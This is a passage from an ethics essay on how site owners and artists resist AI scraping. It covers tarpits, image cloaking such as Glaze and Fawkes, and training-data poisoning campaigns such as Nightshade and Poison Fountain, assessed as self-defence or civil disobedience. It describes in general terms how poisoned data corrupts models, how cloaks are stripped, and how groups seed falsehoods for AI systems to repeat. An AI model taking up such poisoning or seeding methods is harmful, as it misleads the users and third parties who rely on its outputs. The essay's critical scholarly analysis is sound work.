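These results make it hard to treat silence as consent. Under Simmons's conditions, silence counts as consent only if objecting was reasonably easy. A site owner who needs search engines to attract readers cannot easily object when those same search engines pass the site's pages to chatbots. *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, by the owner of a personal website, calls robots.txt a social contract that AI companies have deliberately broken. It also raises the concern that a thorough list of refusals might attract unscrupulous scrapers looking for exclusive material.

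Crawling can also do damage however the content is used. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) notes that excessive crawler traffic can cripple a small server whatever the crawler's operator intends, and finds that limiting the rate of visits is no longer enough to handle the volume. Goetze's analogy of stolen grain fits this case better than it fits copied pictures, because a server busy answering a crawler may be unable to serve readers, while a copied picture is still available to everyone else.

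### Tarpits as a way to enforce a refusal

Tarpits such as Nepenthes, released in January 2025, and Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth slow down crawlers that ignore a site owner's refusal. If the owner has clearly asked crawlers to stay out, and the tarpit is only in the area they were asked to avoid, it affects only crawlers that ignore the request, and they lose only time.

Not every tarpit is as selective as AI Labyrinth or Herman's junk pages. The creator of Nepenthes warned users that the tool cannot tell a search engine's crawler from an AI company's, and that a site running it would probably disappear from search results. Zhang and colleagues also found tarpit pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Common Crawl says that its crawler follows robots.txt, so some tarpits may have trapped it on sites that had not barred it, where there was no refusal to enforce.

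Disappearing from search can badly hurt a site that depends on readers. Somebody's server also has to produce the endless pages, which uses computing power and electricity that the owner may have been trying to save. Nagy evidently found this worthwhile, since Iocaine removed most of his bot traffic. *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* is less sure. It expresses guilt about the possible environmental harm of fighting back, and a suspicion that devising countermeasures would soon take the pleasure out of running a website.

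If a plain block would keep a crawler out, a tarpit isn't needed to protect the site and only adds a penalty. Owners have a better case for a tarpit when crawlers disguise themselves, because a block works only on visitors the owner can identify. Even then, the "offensive" use of Nepenthes needs a justification beyond keeping crawlers away from the real pages.

### From a complaint to a response

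*Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* argues that AI companies took the writer's work without permission, that the law and robots.txt have failed to stop them, and that people therefore need to find other ways to protect themselves. The first claim is often true, and a good deal of evidence supports the second. But together they do not establish which other ways are acceptable.

If someone acts without your consent, you have a complaint against them, but any response still has to be necessary and proportionate, and must not harm people who have done you no wrong. Suppose a neighbour keeps borrowing your bicycle without asking. You may take it back, buy a lock and demand payment for any damage, but you may not cut the brakes, even if the neighbour has ignored every request, because the next rider might be the neighbour's child.

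A site owner who blocks a crawler can easily meet these conditions, since the owner is only withholding pages from a company that had no right to them. Someone who poisons training data has much more to justify, because many people who use the resulting model had no part in the scraping.

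## When is image cloaking a form of self-defence?

Artists cloak a picture to make someone else's model fail, which goes further than refusing to share it. They often describe this as self-defence. Philosophers have worked out fairly exact conditions for self-defence, but mostly by considering cases in which people kill or injure one another, so applying those conditions to a picture posted online takes some care.

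### The conditions for defensive harm

Harming people is normally wrong because they have a right against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two main justifications for harming someone anyway. The first is that the harm is the lesser evil, as when an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. The one person keeps the right not to be killed, so the good done has to be much greater than the harm. The second, which applies in ordinary self-defence, is that the attacker is liable, meaning that through their own conduct they have lost the right not to be harmed in defence of the victim. A liable attacker has no grounds to complain about the harm and no right to fight back.

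Liability begins with an unjust threat, meaning a threat of harm that the victim is not liable to suffer. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it enough that someone will violate your right unless you stop them, even if the wind has blown them into a well and they are falling towards you. Others think that only a blameworthy person can be liable. Jeff McMahan takes a position between these, holding that people are liable if they are morally responsible for the threat, even if they are not to blame. His best-known example is a careful driver who loses control of a well-kept car and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks it fairer for her to suffer for her bad luck than for the pedestrian to, because she chose to do something she knew was risky. Jonathan Quong denies that she is liable. In his view, people become liable by treating others as if they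 lacked rights that they have, and a careful driver does not do that.

These disagreements matter here because many developers sincerely believe they are entitled to train on public pictures. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, discusses "minimally responsible" threateners, who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but not enough to be culpable. They include people who reasonably but mistakenly believe that a morally risky activity will wrong nobody. If training on an artist's work wrongs her, a developer who trains in good faith might be one of them. The artist could justify some harm to that developer on McMahan's view, but none on the view that requires blame. Quong's view would probably give the developer less protection from defensive harm than the driver, because the developer's mistake is about the artist's rights.

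Even someone who is liable to defensive harm is liable only to a proportionate amount. If you can stop someone slapping you only by killing them, you have to put up with the slap. McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits harm to people who are liable, from wide proportionality, which limits harm to people who are not. You may harm an attacker more than they threaten to harm you, but if your defence will also injure a bystander, the good it does has to considerably outweigh that injury.

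Necessity rules out killing an attacker when breaking an arm would be enough, but it does not always require the option that does the least total harm. Suppose a man can save his life either by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself and breaking his own arm. Most people think he may push the attacker. A common explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less than harm to anyone else. The comparison also includes only the options the defender actually has, and it depends partly on how likely each is to work. A gentle method that would almost certainly fail does not rule out a harsher one that would probably succeed. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, is more permissive than most, arguing that culpable aggressors forfeit certain rights even against unnecessary defence.

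Many legal systems also consider whether the attack was imminent. On one view, imminence matters only as evidence that defensive force was necessary, since someone who expects an attack next week can usually go to the police. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan has argued that imminence is a separate condition, because self-defence is a response to aggression and not to a prediction about what somebody will do.

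People also dispute whether a defence needs a reasonable prospect of success. If someone has given you a fatal dose of a poison with no antidote, you cannot save yourself by hurting them. Frowe sets out an account on which force need not be the least harmful way to avert a threat, but "must be a means of averting a threat to count as defensive". That seems to be the right use of the word "defensive", though people may have other good reasons to resist.

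### What changes when the target is a picture

Self-defence in the wider sense covers more than physical attacks. For example, you may push away a pickpocket's hand. The illustrator faces no physical threat, but this mainly affects proportionality, since a threat to someone's income or privacy justifies less harm than a threat to their life.

A bigger difference is that a cloak may do no harm that needs justifying. Most of the conditions on self-defence limit what you may do to other people, and the artist is altering her own picture. The cloak harms only someone who trains a model on that picture, and if they were never entitled to an accurate copy, they have lost nothing they had a right to. A cloak is therefore more like a bulletproof vest than a gun, because people may wear a vest without first establishing that an attacker is liable.

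Unlike a vest, which stops a bullet without misleading anyone, a cloak works by misleading a model, so its use still has to be justified under the same conditions. These should be fairly easy to meet for a cloak that affects only copies of the artist's own work, and much harder for alterations meant to damage a whole model, such as Nightshade's.

Of the usual conditions for self-defence, imminence needs the most adjustment to fit cloaking. Artists have to cloak a picture before anyone collects it, often long before they know who will. Requiring an attack to have begun would rule out all cloaking, but we don't require that of locks. Acting early is a concern because it may hurt someone who would never have attacked, and a lock affects only people who try to open the door.

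### What Fawkes and Glaze do

In 2020, the SAND Lab released Fawkes, a program that cloaks photographs of faces. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) were responding to companies like Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion online photos and trained a model to recognise millions of people without their knowledge. Someone who uses Fawkes alters their photos slightly before posting them. A facial recognition model trained on the altered photos learns the wrong features for that person. When a street camera later captures their real face, the model should mistake them for someone else.

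In the researchers' tests, Fawkes prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. It still worked more than 80% of the time when half the training photos were uncloaked. The researchers warned that a tracker with many uncloaked photos of a person could undo the protection, and that few people control every photo of themselves because friends, employers and newspapers also post them.

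Glaze, which followed in 2023, does something similar for artistic style. For example, a model may mistake a cloaked charcoal portrait for something closer to an abstract painting, so someone who trains it on such work and asks for the artist's style should get a different style.

Style is hard to measure, so the Glaze team had more than 1,100 artists judge the results. In the main tests, 93% rated the protection successful, and 87.2% did when only a quarter of an artist's online work was cloaked. The protection also succeeded more than 85% of the time against attempts to defeat it. 92% of the artists thought the visible changes to the pictures were too small to spoil the value of the art. These artists knew a great deal about style, but the team recruited them through artists' networks when many artists were campaigning against AI, so they may have wanted the tool to work.

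The survey also shows why the artists wanted one. Over 95% posted work online, and 53% of those had already reduced or removed it or expected to. Of that group, 55% thought a smaller online presence would significantly affect their careers.

### Make-up and clothing

Fawkes is meant to affect models trained later, so it does nothing about a camera whose operator already has a good model of your face. Against such cameras, people have tried wearing glasses and hats that make software misidentify them, or patterned clothing that stops it from detecting a person at all.

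It is unclear how useful such items are to ordinary people. Shan and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, objected that the items are conspicuous, require detailed knowledge of the particular system and fail once its operator updates it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) points out that people who alter their appearance have one advantage over people who alter their photos. They can change what they wear in response to a new system, while a photo stays as it was when somebody collected it. Both points can be true, since a pedestrian who doesn't know which system is in use gains little from being able to adapt.

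Being conspicuous is a practical drawback but a moral advantage. A police officer can see the geometric shapes painted across a woman's face, so she deceives no person about what she is doing. The Dazzle Club wore its make-up as a protest, so going unnoticed would have been pointless.

Clothing can also go beyond defence. Smart describes a shop called Adversarial Fashion, which sells garments designed to trigger automated licence plate readers and fill their records with junk. The wearer is adding false entries to a database about other people's movements, not hiding their own car. If an entry matched a real plate, its owner might have to answer for it. Wearing such a garment is sabotage and needs a stronger justification than staying out of the database would.

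### How well the protections have held up

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey on photographs of 530 celebrities. An ordinary facial recognition model failed to recognise people who had cloaked their photos 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. But a model whose trainer had prepared for the cloaks recognised these people as reliably as everyone else. Even without such preparation, each tool failed against at least one newer model that appeared within a year of the tool's release. People who had posted photos using the first version of Fawkes could not regain their protection by switching to an improved version.

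Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trace these failures to the order in which the two sides act. A person who posts a photo can't change its cloak afterwards, but whoever collects the photo can decide later how to use it. The cloak would therefore have to work against every future model for as long as the person looks much the same. The University of Chicago reported in 2021 that Emily Wenger, who helped lead the Fawkes project, had described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with a commercial system. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no such race is possible, because a better cloak doesn't protect photos already posted. They also think it is already too late for most people, whose uncloaked photos have been online for years. They conclude that only legislation can help.

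The test was somewhat artificial, since the photographs were tidy and only one person at a time used a cloak. But that doesn't affect the argument about who acts first, which seems sound and also applies to paintings.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two other tools on the work of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They generated pictures in each artist's style from both cloaked and uncloaked work, and asked people which they preferred. People would choose the pictures based on cloaked work about half the time if the cloaks did nothing, and almost never if they worked perfectly. The researchers' most effective method of defeating the protection brought the typical figure to around 40% or higher for all three tools. Even without any attempt to defeat Glaze, the figure was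 30%, while they calculate that the Glaze team's own results imply 10% at most.

Protection also varied widely between artists, and the tools gave them no way to check how well protected they were. The judges were online workers, not artists. Hönig and colleagues say that most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' limits. They add, reasonably, that ordinary people are the ones who might buy the imitations.

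Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), who made Glaze, responded to an earlier attack in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They found that it had only a limited effect, except on famous historical artists whose work the models had already learned. The same response does not work against the attack by Hönig and colleagues, whose best method did as well against contemporary artists (43.5%) as against historical ones (42.2%).

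The Glaze Project accepted in its reply that the new attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on the second, but said that it often spoiled the pictures too, especially faces and heavily textured work. The project released a strengthened version. It also objected to what it took to be the paper's main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. People use virus scanners and spam filters although neither is perfect, and artists can update their tools and cloak their pictures again.

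Hönig and colleagues actually argued that a weak tool can leave artists worse off if it leads them to publish work they would otherwise have held back. The comparison with virus scanners is only partly right, because an updated scanner protects the same computer as before, while an updated cloak cannot protect a picture that somebody has already downloaded. The updated cloak may still help an illustrator whose best work is yet to come.

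The most recent of these studies, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presents a system that detected 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade, raised no false alarms on unaltered ones, and effectively removed the alterations. The researchers also tested Glaze and report that a single detector can recognise the work of several tools. In a University of Cambridge announcement, they describe LightShed as a call for better defences rather than an attack on the existing ones. According to the announcement, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times.

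### Does a shield have to work?

A defence's chance of success matters morally when the defence hurts someone, because harm that achieves nothing is hard to justify. The less it harms others, the less a low chance of success should count against it. Shooting a man who is about to kill you may be permissible, but it is at least much harder to defend if it cannot save you. If a cloak fails, the person who collected the picture can still use it and has not been harmed. An artist who uses a tool with a small chance of working may be wasting her time, but she isn't wronging anybody.

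This also means that people who value cloaking for its symbolism do not need the theories that philosophers have developed for futile resistance. Daniel Statman imagines a man in a western who is surrounded by killers and can shoot one or two of them but cannot survive. Most people think he is permitted to fire anyway. Statman's explanation is that the man is defending his honour, while Edmund Flanigan treats such resistance as a protest against the wrong. Bowen (2016), in *Necessity and Liability*, objects to the appeal to honour. He argues that anyone who justifies harming an attacker by what it expresses must show why a harmless alternative would not express it as well. This is a serious problem for the man in the western, but hardly one for an artist who knows that Glaze may fail and uses it to show that she does not accept the scraping, because cloaking more or less is the harmless alternative.

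Imperfect protection can still be useful. A bicycle lock that a professional thief can cut still deters people who would have taken an unlocked bicycle. Whether Glaze deters copying in the same way depends on how much effort imitators are willing to make, which none of these studies measured. Hönig and colleagues think that even unskilled imitators could have got past the tools from the beginning. The Glaze Project has presumably heard from many artists who feel better protected, but an artist who hasn't been copied cannot easily tell whether the cloak worked or nobody tried.

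When a cloak is weak, the harm falls mainly on the person using it. Cloaks slightly degrade the pictures that artists rely on to attract clients. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues could detect cloaked photos almost perfectly, and they warn that the police might take an interest in people who use cloaks. Misplaced confidence in a cloak could harm users more than either the degraded pictures or the police attention.

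### Are users misled?

Anyone who promotes a protective tool such as Fawkes should keep in mind the people who will take new risks because they trust it. If the cloak fails for someone who has always posted photos and would have continued anyway, she is roughly where she would have been without it. But someone who has kept his face off the internet for years because he fears a stalker might start posting because he believes Fawkes makes it safe. If the cloak then fails, he loses privacy that he cannot get back.

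The University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*, an early piece of publicity for Fawkes from August 2020, quotes Shawn Shan advising people who already have many photos online to "release even more images of themselves, all cloaked", so that the cloaked ones outnumber the rest. This would have been good advice if Fawkes had gone on working, but it didn't, and people who followed the advice gave trackers more pictures to learn from. On the same page, Ben Zhao, one of the professors on the project, rejects a claim by Clearview's chief executive that the tool came too late and that his company could learn to cope with it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' results support the chief executive on both points.

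None of this shows that the researchers deceived anyone, since they had test results to support their claims. Wenger also said that the tool would not solve every privacy problem. But developers of protective software can predict that others will try to defeat it, so they should hesitate to encourage actions users cannot undo.

The Glaze Project is more careful. Its home page states that Glaze is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry", that future techniques may expose pictures already cloaked, and that the tool does little for styles the main image models already know. It presents Glaze as a way to gain time until law and regulation catch up. An artist who reads this can make a reasonable decision. In mid-2026, however, the page still listed two known attacks on Glaze and did not mention LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues had presented at a major security conference the previous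 August. They may have overstated what they achieved, and the Glaze team is free to say so. But someone deciding whether to post a portfolio would want to know about the dispute, and leaving LightShed off a list of known attacks gives them a false impression, whatever the reason.

Warnings also tend not to reach users. Many artists hear about Glaze from a friend or a forum post that says it "protects your art", and never read the section on limitations. People who pass on such recommendations are partly responsible for their accuracy. It would be more honest to say that Glaze may make copying harder, but isn't a reason to post work that one would otherwise keep private.

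### One illustrator's case

Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* describes Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and makes art for video games. Within a year, several prospective clients left her waiting list and used AI-generated images instead, often ones that resembled her dark, ethereal style. Suppose an illustrator in her position cloaks everything she posts from now on.

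It is not obvious that she faces an unjust threat. Losing clients to a cheaper competitor is not in itself an injustice, even if he has studied her covers, and copyright protects particular works rather than styles. Her complaint has to be that someone broke the terms on which she shared her pictures by using them to build a substitute for her. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich hold that a person can be liable for acting impermissibly even if the act violates nobody's rights, so it might also be enough that this kind of copying is seriously unfair.

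Several people contribute to the threat. A hobbyist might download the illustrator's portfolio and train a company's general image model to imitate her. A website might then host the result, and a publisher might use it for a cover. The hobbyist is the clearest case for liability, particularly if the portfolio asks people not to train on it. The company is further from the harm. In Frowe's example, one woman makes arrows, another dips them in poison and a man shoots them at the victim, and all three seem equally legitimate targets. But the two women know what the man is doing, whereas a company whose general model has thousands of uses may know nothing about the illustrator. The publisher may not know that the picture imitates anyone.

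She does not have to work out how liable each of them is, because a cloak affects only people who train on her pictures. The hobbyist will notice it only if he does so, and then he may lose an evening and end up with pictures in the wrong style. That harm is trivial compared with her income, so narrow proportionality is easy to satisfy. Wide proportionality is slightly less clear, because cloaked pictures can end up in large datasets that other people use, but a cloak that changes only how a model represents one illustrator's style should do them little harm.

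To satisfy necessity, she must have considered gentler methods. She has probably tried some, but the hobbyist can ignore a notice on her portfolio, and a lawsuit may take many years. The only sure way to protect her new work is to stop posting it, which would lose her clients. Necessity does not require this, any more than it requires the man on the ledge to break his own arm to spare his attacker. If the site hosting her portfolio offered an effective way to refuse AI training, cloaking would no longer be necessary, though it would still do so little harm that few people would object.

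She would satisfy even a strict imminence condition, because the imitation has already begun. An illustrator whom nobody has copied yet would not satisfy it, but it is hard to see why she should have to wait until someone copies her, just as people don't have to wait for a burglar before fitting a lock.

The weakest part of her case is whether cloaking will work. Her old pictures are online without cloaks, and Hönig and colleagues found the protection unreliable even when they assumed that every picture was cloaked. She might stop a careless imitator but should not count on stopping a determined one. Since cloaking burdens other people so little, its unreliability is a reason for her to be cautious about what she posts but doesn't rule out using the tool.

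### A suspect who hides from a lawful check

Suppose the police are looking for a man who stabbed someone outside a pub. A court has allowed them, for a week, to compare faces at one railway station with his custody photograph. Fawkes would not help him. According to the University of Chicago's announcement, it has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those used by law enforcement. So he walks through the station in glasses designed to defeat facial recognition.

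He uses much the same technology as the illustrator, and he may harm nobody directly by using it. But if he did stab someone, being identified is not an unjust threat to him. Some philosophers would even call him liable to be identified, in a broad sense of "liable" that covers any burden a person has a duty to bear, such as paying tax. Without an unjust threat, he has nothing to defend himself against, so questions of proportionality and necessity don't arise.

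It is harder to say what a suspect may do if he is innocent and the evidence against him is misleading. The police are then justified in harming someone who has done nothing to deserve it. Philosophers discuss this problem using a case in which an engineer is about to divert a trolley towards one workman to save five people, and they ask whether the workman may resist. Uwe Steinhoff thinks that he may even kill the engineer, because threatening him with unjust harm makes her liable to defensive force even when she is justified in doing so. McMahan and Frowe deny that she is liable. McMahan would still let the workman save himself by a harmless method, such as jamming the switch by remote control, but Frowe would not allow even that.

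Even if the glasses are a harmless method of the kind that McMahan permits, the innocent suspect has a weaker case than the workman. The workman will otherwise die, whereas the suspect will probably have to answer some questions, and he can clear himself in other ways, such as by calling a lawyer or producing a witness. He is more like a homeowner whose house stands in the way of a new road, who is entitled to compensation but not to stop the demolition by force. If the use of the software wrongs the suspect, he can likewise complain and seek damages afterwards.

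The glasses' effect on other people also matters. If they only stop the software from recognising him, the police lose a lead, but if they make it identify him as somebody else, officers may stop that person instead. Avoiding an hour of questions does not justify shifting them onto a stranger.

All of this assumes that the check is both lawful and just. Some governments lawfully use facial recognition to find people who attended a peaceful protest, and a protester who hides from it faces a real injustice. Even in the search for the man with the knife, most people the cameras scan have given the police no reason to look for them. A commuter who wears the same glasses because she objects to the scanning is more like the illustrator than the suspect, though she too would need to be sure that the software will not mistake her for someone else.

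## When is data poisoning a legitimate protest?

An illustrator who cloaks her pictures only wants to stop a model from imitating her, whereas someone who poisons training data wants to make the model worse for other people too, including those who have never copied anybody. That is hard to describe as self-defence, and people who do it often call it protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement that hopes to make AI systems less useful, and calls poisoning both a protest and a genuine security concern. Poisoners do not all object to the same thing, as two of the best-known campaigns show.

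### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Artists run their pictures through Nightshade before posting them, so that image models trained on the pictures learn false associations. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a poisoned model that drew a cow whenever asked for a car, and proposes the tool as a defence against scrapers that ignore opt-out requests. According to MediaNama (2024), the team said its goal was to make training on unlicensed work more expensive, "not to break models". Ben Zhao told a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade gives copyright "a little bit of teeth". The team hopes that developers will eventually find it easier to pay artists for licences.

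The remark about not breaking models is only partly reassuring. Shan and colleagues stress that Nightshade, unlike Glaze, is meant to corrupt the underlying model and so change its behaviour for all users. In their tests the damage spread to related subjects, so poison aimed at fantasy art also affected pictures of dragons. When they combined many separate attacks on one model, it could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. An artist who poisons a few paintings can truthfully say she never intended this, but the toolmakers' published results show that the practice she is joining could lead to it.

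Poison Fountain began in January 2026. According to Futurism, its organisers offer website owners what they call a "practically endless stream of poisoned training data", mostly code containing errors. They write on their website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One organiser told The Register, which first reported the project, that its members work for major American AI companies. The organiser also said that regulation could no longer stop a technology that has spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons".

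The two campaigns differ most in what would satisfy them. Nightshade's makers want developers to stop taking pictures without permission, and a developer who stops will avoid the poison. A developer can sometimes avoid Poison Fountain's material too. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, by default asks crawlers to keep away from the poisoned pages, so it should affect only those that ignore the request. A forum owner who uses it may only want to be left alone. But Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage models, so they would fail if every developer honoured such requests.

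Both campaigns are partly open and partly secret. Nightshade's makers publish their research openly under their own names, but the poisoned pictures are designed to look ordinary. Poison Fountain's organisers have announced what they are doing and why, but not who they are.

### Is poisoning civil disobedience?

In April 2026, three academics at Monash University in Australia argued in The Conversation that data poisoning may be a legitimate protest. They list harms that AI companies may be causing with the state's approval, including harms to privacy, copyright and secure work. Philosophers have long accepted that people may sometimes break the law when lawful practices produce serious injustice, so poisoning might be ethical even where it is illegal. They quote John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system", and cite Rosa Parks, who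 defied segregated seating on an Alabama bus and set off a boycott that lasted more than a year.

On Rawls's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* calls the most widely accepted, civil disobedience is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. Those who engage in it are willing to accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the rule of law in general. Bertram (2018), in *A superb new book on the duty of resistance*, adds that this view presupposes a nearly just society, in which the disobedient are trying to tell their fellow citizens that a grave wrong remains. Parks fits this description well, since everyone on the bus could see what she was doing and the police arrested her for it. The Monash essay relies on Rawls's approval of civil disobedience but does not address whether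 poisoning meets his conditions.

Artists who use Nightshade may not be breaking any law. Data poisoning is not used only by lawbreakers, since the police have taken it up too. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* announces a tool meant to hinder criminals who use AI to make deepfakes and child abuse material. If an artist may lawfully alter her own pictures, she has no punishment to accept. Her act is then an ordinary protest, which is legally easier to justify, but she is still responsible for any harm it does.

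An artist who thinks that copyright law lets developers copy too much could commit civil disobedience only by breaking some other law, because she cannot disobey a permission given to somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a same-sex couple who cannot protest a ban on same-sex marriage by getting married. Most scholars accept indirect disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to, though some prefer the direct kind because it is clearer what the protest is about.

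Poison Fountain's organisers may have good reasons for staying anonymous, since they could lose their jobs or face prosecution. But protesters who break a law can show that they respect it by accepting the consequences, and people who avoid those consequences cannot offer that evidence. Corrupting a model is not violence in the ordinary sense, and "weapons" may only be a figure of speech, but the word fits poorly with an appeal to other people's sense of justice.

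Rawls also thought civil disobedience is justified only if the injustice is serious and clear and ordinary appeals have already failed. Poison Fountain's organisers fear something much worse than lost commissions, but also much less certain. Artists can show that developers have ignored their refusals, but it is too early to say that the courts have failed them.

Rawls sets a further condition that if several groups have equally good reasons to disobey, and the legal order could not survive if they all did so, they ought to coordinate and hold back. Ruining an image model would be far less serious than a collapse of the legal order. But illustrators, photographers and novelists have similar complaints, and the Nightshade tests suggest that many separate acts of poisoning could do damage that none of the poisoners chose. An artist deciding whether to poison her pictures therefore has to consider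 the combined effect of her poisoning and other people's.

### Can hidden poison communicate anything?

Rawls wanted disobedience to be public because he saw it as a way of addressing other citizens. Data poisoning seems badly suited to this, since it works only while developers fail to notice it. A developer who takes a poisoned picture for an ordinary one can't see it as an appeal to conscience. The model's users learn even less, because someone who asks for a car and gets a cow sees a faulty product and has no reason to think of unpaid painters.

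People can communicate through a campaign even if they hide the individual acts. A shop, for example, can put up a sign warning shoplifters about plain-clothes detectives without pointing them out. Nightshade's publicity likewise warned developers that pictures taken without permission might be poisoned. But developers mainly learn from this that using such pictures is now risky, and they may respond by buying better filters instead of licences. They would then have understood the warning but ignored the complaint behind it. Zhao and his colleagues do make that complaint openly, but they communicate it through interviews and papers rather than through the poisoning itself.

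Some people poison AI systems openly. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members post absurd falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was probably a failure of live search, not of training. Reddit took no action against the group because its posts were "clearly satire". The protest reached anyone who read the original post, since they would have understood the joke and probably the point about unreliable AI systems too. But someone who only asked the search engine whether the president was dead got a false answer with no sign that it came from satire.

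Poisoning can also communicate something false. If campaigners cause an AI system to make mistakes so that the public will lose faith in AI, the public is judging AI on evidence the campaigners manufactured. Critics who want to show that chatbots are unreliable can do so honestly by collecting the many errors chatbots already make. Deceiving fellow citizens about the question you want them to decide is much harder to reconcile with protest in a democracy than deceiving a developer who took your work.

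Bowen's objection to harming people in order to express something also applies to data poisoning. Someone who defends poisoning as a message has to explain why a demonstration, a public letter or an obviously labelled fake would not convey it as well. The better answer is that poisoning puts pressure on companies that no longer respond to criticism, which may be a good reason, but it defends poisoning as coercion rather than as a message.

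### Uncivil disobedience and sabotage

Candice Delmas, whose book Bertram was reviewing, thinks philosophers have been too attached to civility. She argues that principled disobedience can be justified, and is sometimes a duty, even when it is covert, evasive, destructive or offensive. Her *Uncivil Disobedience* starts from cases such as the suffragettes, who smashed shop windows and cut telegraph wires to demand the vote, and the hacker collective Anonymous, which attacked Tunisian government websites in solidarity with pro-democracy activists. Calling such acts civil disobedience would stretch the term, but that does not make them wrong.

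Delmas's account seems a better way to think about poisoning than Rawls's, because it doesn't require the poisoner to act openly or wait to be arrested. Delmas still expects resisters to pursue legitimate goals, use the least harmful means they reasonably can, and respect other people's basic interests.

The people in her two cases also lacked political remedies that most poisoners have. The suffragettes had no vote, and Tunisians could not remove their government at an election. An American illustrator can vote, sue and campaign, though these remedies may be slow. Poison Fountain's organisers may have more options still. If they do work for AI companies, they could resign, speak to journalists under their own names or take evidence to a regulator. Insiders who did so would probably be heard, so the claim that only weapons are left is least convincing when it comes from them.

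Sabotage has a long history in labour disputes, and the Monash academics see poisoning as its modern version. Their essay mentions farm workers who broke machinery and hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. The two examples are morally different. Farm workers who break a machine deprive its owner of its use. Hotel workers who salt the sugar reach the owner through a guest, who has no quarrel with them and gets a ruined cup of coffee. (The broken machine may injure third parties as well, but the workers' plan does not depend on it.)

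Data poisoning costs a developer money mainly because the model's users get worse answers, and those users may not notice. A programmer, for example, may use faulty code for months. The Monash academics raise this problem themselves, pointing out that people trust AI systems too much and will keep relying on them after the outputs have become misleading or nonsensical. In Stuff's version of the essay, they say that poisoning could then contribute to the harms it is meant to resist.

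This objection is more damaging than the paper allows. The paper suggests that protecting elections or preventing suicide might justify poisoning, but a less reliable model is not obviously better for either purpose, and it may well be worse if people keep trusting it. The objection also applies to Poison Fountain, whose organisers want to save humanity from machine intelligence, because a powerful system that makes unpredictable mistakes is one of the things that people worried about AI fear. The organiser who spoke to The Register also said that nobody can stop the technology's advance. On Frowe's account, force counts as defensive only if it is a means of averting a threat, and it is unclear how damaging models in this way would avert this one. Poisoning might slow developers down, which could be worth something, but the organisers would need to show that it does.

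Nightshade is easier to defend by comparison. Its makers want developers to pay for pictures, and making scraped pictures unreliable for training could plausibly lead developers to do so. A user who asks a poisoned model for a car and gets a cow will also usually notice the error.

### A tool for people with little power

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more sympathetic account in their 2015 book *Obfuscation*. They define obfuscation as adding misleading or confusing information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. One example is AdNauseam, a browser tool Nissenbaum helped create, which is meant to make a person's record of ad clicks useless. The book presents obfuscation as a tool of the weak, for people who can't refuse to be tracked, don't know what happens to their data and can't hold anyone to account for it. Demanding complete honesty from people in that position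 mostly benefits those who track them.

The book also takes seriously the ethical objections that obfuscation is dishonest and wasteful, amounts to free riding, and pollutes data that others rely on. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) think that such arguments apply directly to all types of data poisoning.

Dishonesty is the hardest charge to deny, but it may be the easiest to answer, at least when the only party deceived is a company that ignored a refusal. The charge of waste is more complicated. When someone clicks on advertisements to hide their real interests, the wasted effort is a side effect. Nightshade's makers want to impose costs, so some waste is intended. Whether it is excessive depends on whether it leads to licensing or only to an endless contest between poisoning and filtering.

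Free riding means enjoying a benefit without contributing your share. A person who blocks or confuses advertisers free rides by using websites funded through other people's data. An illustrator who has never wanted an image generator isn't free riding in this way, because she gets nothing from the system she poisons. A programmer who relies on an AI assistant every day while serving poisoned data to its crawler is free riding, and so is an employee who draws a salary from an AI company while secretly trying to ruin its product. The employee has probably also promised not to sabotage it.

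Data poisoning can make sense as a way for the weak to resist the strong, but the most serious objection to it is that polluted data may hurt people weaker than either. AdNauseam mainly corrupts one person's own record, although advertisers who pay for false clicks would complain. Poisoned data in a public dataset may reach a hospital's researchers or a student's first model. Vincent and colleagues say poisoning could do many kinds of harm in systems that improve accessibility, block hate speech or support medical decisions. They also think that poisoning a shared resource such as Wikipedia would very likely do more harm than good, since it would hurt readers everywhere and companies that nobody meant to target.

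### Data leverage

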